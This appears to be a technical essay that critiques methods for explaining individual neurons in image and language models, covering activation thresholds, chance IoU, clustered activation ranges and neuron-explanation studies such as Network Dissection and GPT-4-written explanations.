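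The small variation between neurons also suggests that the high scores for cluster 1 have little to do with individual neurons. The standard deviation of its IoU is only 0.02, so nearly all neurons score close to 0.27. For cluster 5, the standard deviation is 0.05 around a mean of 0.09. If the lowest activations of different neurons matched different concepts, some would probably match much better than others, as happens at the top of the range. We would expect scores this uniform if they depended mainly on mask size.

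Chance IoU could produce a similar decline from cluster 1 to cluster 5. Suppose that 60% of a neuron's activations are non-zero and follow the exponential distribution, and that a formula covers half of all pixels but has no relation to the neuron:

| Cluster | Share of pixels in the range | Chance IoU | Reported IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.12 |
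| 4 | 4.5% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 1.1% | 0.01 | 0.09 |

In this illustration, chance could explain most or all of the score for the two lowest clusters but only about an eighth of the score for the highest. The highest cluster therefore has the best evidence of a real match, even though its IoU is the lowest. The 60% and 50% figures are invented, and other values would change the size of the effect but not its direction. La Rosa and colleagues define a measure for the average size of an activation mask but leave it out of their tables of scores. With it, we could calculate chance precision directly instead of assuming a distribution.

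Replacing IoU with precision doesn't solve the problem. La Rosa repeated the search with precision as the target and reached an average precision of 0.68, but recall and IoU both fell to 0.01. For cluster 1, precision was 0.89 and recall rounded to zero. The problem is the same as with "sail", but worse in a range that covers a quarter of the pixels, because a tiny concept can easily lie almost entirely within it. La Rosa also rejects recall as a target, because it would favour formulas made of the most widespread colours.

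### Other networks and another dataset

La Rosa and colleagues repeated the comparison with other networks and with Pascal, a probing dataset that here has labels only for colours, objects and parts. Each of these tests used 50 randomly chosen neurons. This table gives the mean IoU:

| Network and training data | Probing dataset | Top 0.5%, formula | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 |
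|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, scenes | Pascal | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | ADE20K | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| AlexNet, scenes | ADE20K | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | ADE20K | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| DenseNet-161, scenes | ADE20K | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

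The pattern is nearly the same in AlexNet and in both versions of ResNet-18. The high scores for the lowest activations do not depend on scene labels, since they also appear with Pascal, which has none. VGG-16 has lower scores overall. Its IoU does not fall steadily, though cluster 1 still scores highest by a wide margin.

In DenseNet-161, clusters 2 and 3 have the highest scores. La Rosa and colleagues explain that the layer they examined has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative and those close to zero fall into the middle clusters. The highest IoU therefore occurs at activations near zero, not at the lowest ones. This fits the mask-size explanation, because the middle clusters are the largest if most activations are close to zero. They write that their analysis of ResNet-18 also holds for DenseNet-161, which is true of the higher average but not of the order of the clusters.

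The scores don't support the thesis's broader claim of better formulas "across all considered clusters, models, and datasets". In ResNet-18 with ADE20K, precision is lower for clusters 3 and 4 (0.16 and 0.15) than for formulas at the usual cutoff (0.18). In VGG-16, cluster 5 has a slightly higher IoU than the usual cutoff but lower precision (0.08 vs. 0.10) and sample coverage (0.24 vs. 0.28).

### Ten or fifteen clusters

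La Rosa and colleagues also tried more clusters, again on 50 randomly chosen neurons. These are the averages over all clusters:

| Clusters | IoU | Precision | Recall | Sample coverage | Explanation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.44 |

The mean IoU falls by more than half between five and fifteen clusters, though they describe the loss as marginal. Much of this drop would happen even if the formulas described the neuron just as well, because with more clusters each mask is smaller and a formula has fewer positions it can match.

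Each pixel's activation belongs to at most one cluster, so if all clusters had the same formula, its precisions for the different clusters could add up to at most 1. The average precision could then be at most 1 divided by the number of clusters, which is 0.20 for five clusters, 0.10 for ten and 0.07 for fifteen. The reported averages are slightly above these limits, which is possible only because the clusters have different formulas. Relative to these limits, ten and fifteen clusters do somewhat better than five, so their lower scores are not a good reason to prefer five.

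A better reason to use few clusters is that many of the formulas that more clusters add are repeats. When La Rosa and colleagues read through the formulas, less than about 30% were new compared with those from fewer clusters. La Rosa says that 75% repeat across neighbouring clusters when the number of clusters is high. He suspects that k-means may be partly responsible and that a clustering algorithm designed for this task could make a larger number worthwhile. Fifteen clusters also take three times as long to explain as five.

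However, if the activations in two ranges have no relation to any concept, the search tends to return the same large formula for both. Repeated formulas in neighbouring ranges therefore don't show that a neuron responds to the same thing throughout them.

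## Do the formulas for lower activations describe what the neuron does?

La Rosa and colleagues found that many different neurons shared the same few formulas in the two lowest activation ranges. Most of these formulas combined colours with each other, as in "black OR blue OR grey", or with a very common concept, as in "black OR blue OR sky". We learn little about a neuron from a formula that fits most other neurons equally well.

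### The control with untrained networks

La Rosa and colleagues ran their method on untrained networks, whose weights are random, and all five ranges received formulas of this kind. They therefore call such formulas default labels. They call a range unspecialized if its whole formula is a default label, and weakly specialized if the formula starts like a default label but ends with a different concept.

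They classified the ranges of 128 randomly chosen units in ResNet-18, where the examined layer has a ReLU, and DenseNet-161, where it has none:

| Network | Type of range | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 | Cluster 4 | Cluster 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Unspecialized | 93% | 37% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18 | Weakly specialized | 0% | 3% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| DenseNet-161 | Unspecialized | 5% | 60% | 95% | 30% | 5% |
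| DenseNet-161 | Weakly specialized | 5% | 12% | 2% | 17% | 2% |

In both networks, default labels are most common in the cluster with activations close to zero, which is the lowest cluster in ResNet-18 and the middle one in DenseNet-161.

La Rosa and colleagues suggest that neurons either recognize nothing specific at these activations or purposely ignore the concepts there. Chance IoU predicts the result for untrained networks, because colours are the most widespread concepts in the dataset, although La Rosa calls that result surprising in his thesis.

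An untrained network's random filters still respond to brightness and edges, so its activations differ somewhat from a random mask. "Black" may therefore correctly describe where an untrained neuron is active. Even so, the control shows that a neuron can get a default label without having learned anything.

The control also supports the formulas for higher ranges. Untrained networks get default labels even for their highest activations, while the trained ResNet-18 gets almost none in its top three clusters, so training seems to have produced the specific formulas there. But La Rosa and colleagues don't report mask sizes for the untrained networks. If an untrained neuron's activations are spread more evenly, its highest cluster contains more pixels, and a default label could score highest for that reason alone.

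DenseNet-161 has specific formulas for both its highest and lowest activation ranges, including 90% of the lowest, which contain its most negative activations. A cutoff at the top 0.5% would miss those lowest ranges. But DenseNet-161 normally applies a ReLU between its last feature layer and its classifier. If La Rosa and colleagues recorded the activations before that step, the formulas for negative ranges describe differences that the network discards.

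### From general concepts to specific ones

La Rosa and colleagues also report "progressive specialization" in layers with a ReLU. A neuron's lower activation ranges match general concepts, such as buildings or sky, and its higher ranges match more specific objects. For example, the formulas for unit 455 describe streets in increasingly specific contexts from one cluster to the next. The pattern also appears within images, where the lower activations often surround the object that the higher activations mark.

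Interpolation could produce this spatial pattern by itself. Suppose the positions in the activation grid are 30 pixels apart in the enlarged image, and one position has an activation of 3 while its neighbours have 0. Interpolation then gives a value of 2 at 10 pixels from the peak towards a neighbour, and 1 at 20 pixels. The range from 1 to 2 therefore contains a ring around the peak, although the network never computed a value between 0 and 3. If the peak is on a car and much of the ring is on the street, "street" may get the highest score for the lower range even if the neuron responds only to cars.

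Mask size has an effect in the same direction. "Building" would often score higher than "window" in a low range simply because the range contains more pixels and buildings cover more of them than windows do.

Neither effect rules out progressive specialization in unit 455. A good test would be to repeat the formula search for a low activation range, using only photographs in which the neuron never reaches a higher range. If "street" is still clearly the highest-scoring formula, the neuron responds to streets themselves and not just to something that is usually on them.

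### Unrelated concepts in different ranges

Some neurons have formulas that don't form this kind of progression. Unit 368 matches windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that about 85% responded to unrelated concepts. The other 15% had related concepts at every level. They warn that this judgement is subjective and that the numbers are only an indication.

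The 2023 paper and the thesis both give a figure of 15% but describe different criteria, so it isn't clear exactly what was counted. In the paper, a neuron passes only if the formulas for all its ranges are related to each other. The thesis instead requires the concepts within each formula to be related, and it ignores default labels. A neuron with "windmill" in one range and "closet" in another would fail the paper's test but pass the thesis's.

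The increase from the 31% that Mu and Andreas found at the highest activations to 85% doesn't show that low activations are more mixed than high ones. A neuron with five formulas has more chances of having one that joins unrelated concepts than a neuron with a single formula. If each formula had a 31% chance of joining unrelated concepts, independently of the others, 1 − 0.69⁵ = 84% of neurons would have at least one such formula. This comparison is rough, because the formulas for neighbouring ranges are not independent and Mu and Andreas judged longer formulas.

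### Masking one range at a time

La Rosa and colleagues also tested whether the different ranges affect the network's output. They masked the activations in one range and counted how often the predicted class changed, reasoning that masking a range the network does not use should never change a prediction. According to the thesis, they did this in the last layer before the classifier.

The last column of this table gives their results. The two middle columns are not measurements. They are estimates that assume, as in the earlier illustration, that 60% of activations are non-zero and follow an exponential distribution:

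| Masked range | Share of non-zero activations (estimate) | Share of total activation removed (estimate) | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 0.8% | 5% | 12.9% |
| Cluster 1 | 45% | 12% | 9.7% |
| Cluster 2 | 29% | 27% | 12.9% |
| Cluster 3 | 17% | 29% | 12.3% |
| Cluster 4 | 7% | 22% | 11.6% |
| Cluster 5 | 2% | 9% | 13.8% |

La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the full spectrum of activations affects the network's decisions. Their result contradicts the idea that only the highest activations matter. But they don't describe any control for how much activation each mask removes, so we can't compare the importance of the ranges.

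If the estimates are roughly right, a high activation affects predictions far more, on average, than a low one. Masking cluster 5 changes more predictions than masking cluster 1, although it affects about 1/24 as many positions. It also changes more predictions than masking cluster 3, although it removes only a third as much total activation. The nearly equal percentages in the last column would not show this large difference between the ranges.

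ResNet-18 averages each neuron's activations over all positions before passing them to a linear classifier, so the classifier receives the same input whether a neuron has an activation of 5 at one position or 1 at five positions. Low activations therefore add to the class scores in the same way as high ones, and masking a range can change predictions even if the formula for that range is completely wrong.

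A matched control would remove the same total activation from randomly chosen positions. To also test the formula, we could mask only the part of the range where the formula is true, and compare this with removing an equal amount of activation where it is false. If the formula describes something the network uses, the two masks should affect different classes.

### Ablation with an equal number of images

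Oikarinen and Weng (2024) give better evidence on the size of the effect in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*. They set the activations of each neuron in ResNet-50 to zero, one neuron at a time. For every image in ImageNet's validation set, they measured the change in accuracy and in loss (the error that training tries to minimize). They expressed each change as a share of the network's total, averaged the two, and called the result the neuron's impact on that image.

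They then ranked the images by the neuron's average activation and calculated how much of its total impact came from the top of the ranking. If all images mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the impact. The averages over neurons were:

| Images with the highest activations | First layer | Last block of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
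| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

Oikarinen and Weng conclude that explaining only the highest activations is not enough, since several methods use 100 images or fewer, which covers less than 2% of a neuron's impact. The table also gives a reason to start with the highest activations, because in the last block an image in the top 0.2% has ten times as much impact as the average image, while the lower half of the images accounts for only about 15% of the total impact.

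The method probably overstates the importance of weakly activating images. It adds up the absolute values of the effects, so thousands of tiny changes in loss count towards the total even if half of them lower it and half raise it. Such changes would show that removing a neuron slightly disturbs the output, but not that its low activations represent a concept.

Oikarinen and Weng extend their criticism to Network Dissection, but their table doesn't measure what Network Dissection leaves out. They rank whole images by average activation, whereas Network Dissection selects individual positions. The last block of ResNet-50 normally produces 49 positions per image, so the top 0.5% of positions is about one for every four images. Those positions could come from far more than 0.2% of the images, including images with a low average because only a small object activates the neuron.

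### One weighted sum for the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, rather than with a separate formula for each activation range. If the weights are 3 for "snow" and 1 for "dog", the predicted activation is three times the probability that the image shows snow plus the probability that it shows a dog. An image with only a dog has a lower predicted activation than one with only snow. A weighted sum could therefore explain why two ranges get different formulas without assuming that the neuron has a separate code for each range.

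Neuron 136 activates most strongly on images of snow and skiing, and its lower activations often come from dogs and similar animals. A label based on the highest activations leaves out the animals. The two roles may overlap, since photographs of sled dogs contain both snow and dogs. About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, so we should also expect about 12% of the images in any range to show dogs by chance. Neuron 140, in contrast, responds to birds throughout its range, though the kinds of birds vary across it.

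The search chooses up to ten concepts per neuron by fitting the weighted sum to 70% of the images. Oikarinen and Weng then predict activations for images held out from the fitting and calculate their correlation with the real activations. In ResNet-50's second-to-last layer, the average correlation for weighted sums was 0.38 when an image-and-text model estimated which concepts were present, and 0.29 with the dataset's own labels. The average was 0.12 for the labels from Network Dissection.

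This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of including lower activations, because a sum of several concepts has an advantage over a single label, and only the sums had been fitted to predict activations. Oikarinen and Weng didn't test the clustered formulas. They object that up to 15 concepts per neuron, combined in complicated ways, are hard to understand, and they believe a weighted sum can be as complete but simpler.

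A neuron clearly does something at lower activations, but even the weighted sums of a few concepts leave most of its activity unexplained. A correlation of 0.38 means they explain about 14% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Oikarinen and Weng also replaced the real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's loss. On a scale where 0 is no better than always using the neuron's average and 1 is perfect, the best method scored 0.07.

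### Images just below the top

*CLIP-Dissect* (2022), an earlier method by the same two researchers, labels a neuron from its most activating images. To test whether the labels also fit lower activations, they sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the most interpretable neurons in two layers each of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The labels fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images in the wider samples were only slightly related to them. Labels for colours fitted the wider samples better than labels for more complex concepts did.

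This can happen even if a neuron detects its concept perfectly. ImageNet's validation set contains 50 photographs of each class, or 0.1% of the total. A perfect detector for one class would fill the top 0.1% with that class, so the other 90% of the top 1% would show other classes. Oikarinen and Weng say the result is somewhat expected because the dataset has few images of each complex concept.

### Middle activations of output neurons

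*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan, 2024) examines whether images that get middling scores from output neurons reveal shortcuts, such as recognizing an object by its usual location. Each output neuron gives a score for one class.

They first trained a small network to classify squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, the location matched the shape, with squares on the left. The six images with the highest scores for "square" were all large squares and didn't reveal the location shortcut. Among six random images with scores near zero, three showed other shapes on the left and one showed a square there. This example is suggestive but very small. If a third of all images had their shape on the left, at least four out of six random images would have it there about 10% of the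 time.

The test on photographs is stronger. The network had to recognize blonde hair in CelebA, a collection of portraits in which fewer than 1% of the training images showed blonde men. O'Mahony and colleagues selected 3,839 of the 162,770 training images because their scores were near zero. They removed images whose labels a second model disputed, sorted the rest into three clusters and looked at 50 images from each. One cluster contained clearly blonde people with short hair or other features that the network associated with men. They retrained the final layer on this cluster and some random images.

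They did the same with Waterbirds, in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. This table gives the accuracy in the worst group, such as blonde men, and the average accuracy:

| Dataset | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 47.8% | 85.5% | 95.4% | 90.9% |
| Waterbirds | 68.4% | 87.8% | 98.1% | 97.3% |

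Using only the middle range mattered, because when O'Mahony and colleagues clustered all of CelebA instead, none of the clusters revealed the shortcut. However, they didn't compare the middle range with an equally small set of misclassified images. The middle range contained 55% of the network's errors, so selecting errors directly might have worked too. An older method, which retrains the network with more weight on images with high loss, reaches 81.1% accuracy on the worst group in CelebA and 86.7% on the worst group in Waterbirds, although it needs some group labels to choose its settings.

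These results are also hard to apply to hidden neurons. For an output neuron, a score near zero often means that the network is unsure about the class, so it makes sense to look for difficult or unusual images around that score. A middling activation of a hidden neuron has no such fixed meaning. O'Mahony and colleagues leave hidden layers to future work.

### When the highest activations are enough

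O'Mahony and colleagues accept that the highest activations give a good approximation for many purposes. The top range is the best choice for a first label because it has the clearest matches above chance and almost no default labels, and each image in it has more effect on the output. People also find it easier to understand. Oikarinen and Weng cite a 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, which found that people can often understand the very highest activations but quickly have difficulty with wider ranges.

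The label is less useful for predicting what switching off the neuron will do. A user who knew neuron 136 only as a snow detector would not expect switching it off to affect the network's output for photographs of dogs. Formulas for lower activation ranges could help the user anticipate such effects, provided that they fit better than the formulas the same search finds for an untrained network with masks of the same size.

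## What changes when the neuron belongs to a language model?

Text has no pixels, so a researcher must first choose the unit of text for which a formula is true or false. In their 2020 experiment on text, Mu and Andreas used pairs of sentences from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither.

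### Formulas over pairs of sentences

The network was a BiLSTM, an older kind of language model that reads each sentence word by word in both directions. It turns the two sentences into lists of numbers, and two layers of 1,024 neurons each combine these lists into a prediction. It was trained on SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Mu and Andreas examined the neurons in the second layer, using 10,000 pairs from SNLI's validation set as the probing dataset.

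Each pair counts as one location, so a concept is true or false for the pair as a whole. The concepts are the 2,000 most common words and the parts of speech, with separate versions for the premise and the hypothesis. Four more concepts are true when the sentences share more than 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of their distinct words, respectively. Mu and Andreas also added an operator, NEIGHBORS, which takes a word and uses OR to join the five words most similar to it.

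They did not use a top-quantile threshold here. The neurons have a ReLU, so Mu and Andreas counted a neuron as active on a pair whenever its activation was above zero. They left out neurons that were active on fewer than 500 pairs (5%). These are three of their formulas with five concepts, where "P" stands for the premise and "H" for the hypothesis:

| Unit | Their description | Formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
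| 870 | gender-sensitive | (((P:man AND NOT H:man) OR H:eating) AND NOT P:woman) OR H:dancing | 0.123 |
| 99 | high overlap | (overlap above 75% AND NOT H:adjective AND NOT P:people) OR P:basket OR P:tv | 0.118 |
| 473 | unclear | (P:singular noun OR P:plural noun) AND NOT H:sleeping AND NOT H:alone AND NOT H:nobody | 0.586 |

Unit 870 pushes the network towards "contradiction", and its formula mostly describes pairs in which the premise mentions a man and the hypothesis doesn't. The neuron seems to respond to more than the formula covers. In one of the pairs that activate it most strongly, the premise is about a guy and the hypothesis is about a woman, but the formula is false because it includes the word "man" and not "guy".

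Unit 99 makes the network more likely to answer "implies" when the two sentences share most of their words. This is a known shortcut in such models, and it fails when the sentences use the same words to say different things.

### Why the unclear neuron has the highest score

Unit 473 has by far the highest IoU of the three, yet Mu and Andreas count it among the neurons that their concepts do not explain well. Its IoU is probably high because the masks are large. Nearly every premise contains a noun, so the formula is true for nearly every pair.

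Mu and Andreas don't say how often the neuron is active or the formula is true, but suppose the figures are 60% and 90% of the pairs. If the two were unrelated, they would overlap on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the pairs, and at least one would hold on 60 + 90 − 54 = 96%. The chance IoU would therefore be 0.54/0.96, or 0.56, and the highest possible IoU would be 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. The reported 0.586 would be only slightly above chance.

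We can also work backwards from the score to the precision. This table does so for unit 473 and for unit 870, assuming that unit 870 is active on 10% of the pairs and its formula is true for 10%:

| Unit | Chance IoU | Reported IoU | Active on all pairs (assumed) | Active on pairs where the formula is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 473 | 0.56 | 0.586 | 60% | 62% |
| 870 | 0.05 | 0.123 | 10% | 22% |

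Under these assumptions, the formula for unit 870 more than doubles the probability that the neuron is active, while the formula for unit 473 barely changes it.

The part of the formula for unit 473 that excludes "sleeping" and "nobody" may still be right. They are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in the dataset, and the neuron pushes the network away from "contradiction", so it may well be inactive on pairs that contain them. But so few pairs contain them that excluding them hardly affects the score.

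Other neurons have the same problem. When Mu and Andreas allowed only one concept, the best label was "the premise contains a singular noun" for 17 neurons and "the hypothesis contains a singular noun" for another 14. These labels resemble the colour formulas that many image neurons share at low activations.

### Zero or the top 0.5%?

A threshold at zero has a clear meaning after a ReLU, because a neuron with zero activation contributes nothing to the next layer. But the resulting masks range from 5% of the pairs to possibly all of them, so we can't compare two neurons' IoUs without knowing how often each is active.

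Counting only the top 0.5% of activations as active would rule out the formula for unit 473, because its IoU could then be at most 0.5/90, or 0.006. However, 0.5% of 10,000 pairs is only 50 pairs, few enough for rare words to match by luck. Suppose a vocabulary has 4,000 concepts, each true for ten pairs and none related to the neuron. About four of them will still be true for two or more of the 50 pairs. If we use OR to join three concepts that have two such hits each and no pairs in common, the formula has 6 hits and a union of 74. Its IoU is then 0.08, the same as the average for three-concept formulas in the image classifier.

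A researcher who wants a tight threshold for whole sentences therefore needs many more sentences, or a second set to test the highest-scoring formula on.

### Better explanations, worse predictions

The correlation of −0.60 between IoU and accuracy mentioned earlier comes from this network. Mu and Andreas compared the IoU of each neuron's best three-concept formula with the network's accuracy on the pairs where the neuron was active.

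They attribute the negative correlation to the concepts available to the formulas. Whether one sentence implies another depends on what the sentences mean, which formulas over single words can't express, so a neuron that such a formula describes well probably relies on a shortcut. In line with this, the correlation is strongest for short formulas.

The explanation is plausible, but IoU also rises with the share of pairs on which a neuron is active. A neuron that is active on nearly all pairs has an accuracy close to the network's average, whatever its formula. The correlation doesn't separate this effect from the quality of the formulas, so recomputing it with IoU measured relative to chance would be a useful check.

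Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to write inputs that the network misclassifies. The formula for unit 39 is mainly "the hypothesis contains 'nobody'". They took a premise about three women preparing a meal and changed the hypothesis from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer changed from "implies" to "neither", but the network predicted "contradiction". The word causes an error in the predicted direction, but this doesn't show that unit 39 alone is responsible, because a new word changes the activations of many neurons.

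### Tokens, texts and the last position

Current language models are transformers, whose neurons have one activation per token (a word or a piece of a word). The location can therefore be a token or a whole text. For a whole text, we need a rule that reduces its many activations to one.

Suppose a text has 20 tokens, and a neuron has an activation of 6 at "Paris" and 0 everywhere else. With a cutoff of 1, the result depends on the rule:

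| Rule | Value | Is the neuron active? |
|---|---|---|
| Count each token separately | 6 at one token, 0 at the others | at 1 of 20 tokens |
| Highest value in the text | 6 | yes |
| Average over the text | 0.3 | no |
| Value at the last token | 0 | no |

Researchers use all of these. *ActivationReasoning* (2025), a method that turns internal activations into yes/no statements for logical reasoning, has one version for tokens and another for whole texts, which takes the average by default. *CSP-Atlas* (2026), a study of a transformer for Python code, records only the last token, on the grounds that it can draw on all the earlier ones.

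Scoring each text by the neuron's highest activation makes long texts look more active. If a neuron is active at a random 1% of tokens, it is active somewhere in about 10% of texts with 10 tokens but in 63% of texts with 100 tokens. A formula that is true for long texts would then score above chance, even though the neuron is active at random.

The choice also changes what the connectives mean. "Man AND woman" is true for any text that contains both words, but false at every token, just as "cat AND dog" is false at every pixel. A formula like the one for unit 870, which compares two sentences, makes sense only for whole texts.

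### Concepts that depend on context

An image dataset can mark the pixels of a boat once, and that mask is correct for every neuron. Text often has no single correct mask, because in a model that processes text from left to right, the activation at a token can depend on any earlier token. For example, a neuron might be active at "speaks" only if the text has already mentioned a Canadian city. A mask that marks only the city's name would miss this activity. The right concept is "a Canadian city came earlier", which is true at every token after the name.

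Programs can easily label words and parts of speech. Topics and sentiments usually have one label for the whole text, like scene labels in image datasets, so the labels don't show where in the text they occur. For other concepts, researchers increasingly use another language model to judge whether the concept applies, and that model's mistakes then count as errors in the formula.

### Negative activations and values that are never zero

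A threshold at zero works less well in transformers because activations often have both signs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) treats the two signs separately, listing neurons with a plus or a minus and giving a description for that sign. *CSP-Atlas* instead counts a neuron as active if its absolute value exceeds the cutoff. For a neuron with strongly positive values on city names and strongly negative ones on months, the absolute-value cutoff produces one mask covering both, and the best formula would be "city OR month".

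Some studies use "neuron" to mean one number in a transformer's hidden state, the list of values that passes from layer to layer. These values are rarely exactly zero. If they are spread evenly around zero, a cutoff at zero makes the neuron active at half of all locations, and an unrelated concept that is also true at half of them has an IoU of 0.33.

A top-quantile threshold avoids these large masks, but what it selects depends on the choices above:

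| Case | What the top 0.5% selects | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 1 token in 200 | If "the" makes up 5% of tokens, its IoU can't exceed 0.1 |
| Whole texts | 1 text in 200 | A small dataset leaves few active texts |
| Signed activations | Only the highest positive values | Strongly negative values count as inactive |
| Values that are never zero | One end of a continuous spread | No gap separates active from inactive |

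For signed activations, a second mask for the lowest 0.5% would cover the other direction.

### Top examples that change with the corpus

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a neuron's highest activations can be misleading in text. BERT, an early transformer, represents each sentence as 768 numbers at a special marker placed before the first word. Bolukbasi and colleagues treated each number as a neuron and, for each one, looked at the ten sentences with the highest values.

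For neuron 221, the top sentences in a set of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia sentences, the top examples described historical events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking objects out of bags and pockets. The top sentences in each set share an obvious theme, and a person who had seen only one set would probably have accepted its theme as the neuron's meaning.

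People who didn't know whether they were looking at a neuron's top examples or random sentences found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets and 14% of the random sets. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four corpora. The study reports a total of 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, so these seem to be sets of sentences, and the average of 2.5 may come from only a few neurons.

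Unusual sentences are also overrepresented at the top of the ranking. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences that differ most from the others account for 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in the top ten for 56 neurons. Different neurons could therefore get the same formulas for their highest activations because they share these sentences. However, the changing themes persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed them from the data.

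They also looked at the whole range of activations, dividing the sentences into five equal groups by activation and counting how often each of 915 common tokens appeared in each group. In a single corpus, the frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of the neuron–token combinations, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in all four corpora for 1.9% of the combinations, far more than chance would produce. So some neurons have a consistent relation to particular words, but the trend may be too slight to notice in ten sentences.

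One precaution is to search for a formula on one corpus and recompute its IoU on another. The ranges of the top ten activations overlapped for only 38% of corpus pairs, so a single activation threshold for a mixture of corpora could select sentences mostly from one of them.

### Verbal explanations tested for false alarms and misses

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on ten texts, five containing the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The explanation's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

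In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the best explanations, all with a score of at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on the words the explanation describes and on no others. To find false alarms, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. To find misses, they searched a large corpus for words on which the neuron was active and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered them. If a phrase had several tokens, they used the highest activation.

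The average precision was 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the real ones do contain information. But a neuron explained as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300, higher scores from GPT-4 weren't associated with higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

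Huang and colleagues give an example of a wrong explanation that can get a perfect score. A neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses the five texts that activate the neuron most, which all contain "2000", and five random texts. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the random texts have only about a 0.5% chance of revealing the mistake. A test that draws examples from the explanation would find it immediately.

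We shouldn't compare Huang and colleagues' F1 with scores from images. Half of their test comes from words chosen because they fit the explanation, whereas a pixel count reflects how common each concept is. Their test is also demanding because they counted any value above zero as active, while GPT-4 wrote its explanations from high activations. Their main results use only this cutoff, so it is unclear how much the explanations would improve at higher activations.

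Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect the network's output. For example, they gave the network a sentence about the year after 2023 but replaced some neurons' activations with those from the same sentence about 2000. If those neurons encode the year, the network should answer 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did no better than random ones. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words did much better, but hundreds of them were needed. A single neuron was not enough for any of the tasks.

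Their last objection is that explanations in ordinary language are vague. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" doesn't make clear whether a question mark counts. A logical formula avoids this problem as long as its concepts have exact masks. But if a language model has to decide which tokens count as "related to pizza", the concept is still vague.

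### Activation ranges in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama

*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct study of activation ranges in language models. Haider and colleagues start with a concept, such as "sports news", and look for its range, whereas the clustered method for images starts with ranges and looks for a formula for each. They collect a neuron's activations on all texts with that label and take the interval within 2.5 standard deviations of the mean. The neurons are entries of the hidden state near the end of the network.

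For a given concept, the activations roughly follow a bell curve. According to the abstract, the curves of different concepts have "minimal overlap". The paper's measurements support this for BERT on DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia texts in 14 categories, where 86% of the comparisons between two concepts have an overlap below 25%. They don't support it for Llama-3.2-3B, the most recent of the models. On texts labelled by emotion, 4% of Llama's comparisons have an overlap below 25%, and 42% have one above 75%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge partial overlap as a limitation.

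An interval of 2.5 standard deviations on each side is also very wide. If two concepts have bell curves of equal width, we can calculate how much of the second concept falls into the range of the first:

| Distance between the two means, in standard deviations | Share of the second concept inside the first concept's range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 3 | 31% |
| 4 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

Suppose there are 14 equally common topics, and the other 13 all have mean activations two standard deviations away from the first topic's mean. The first topic's range contains 99% of its own texts, but only 10% of the texts in the range are about that topic, compared with 7% of all texts. An activation in the range is therefore only weak evidence that a text is about the topic.

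The same bell curves show why top examples look convincing. If two equally common topics have means one standard deviation apart, about 96% of the texts in the top 0.5% belong to the topic with the higher mean, so the neuron seems to respond only to that topic. But only about 1% of that topic's texts are in the top 0.5%, and the two curves mostly overlap.

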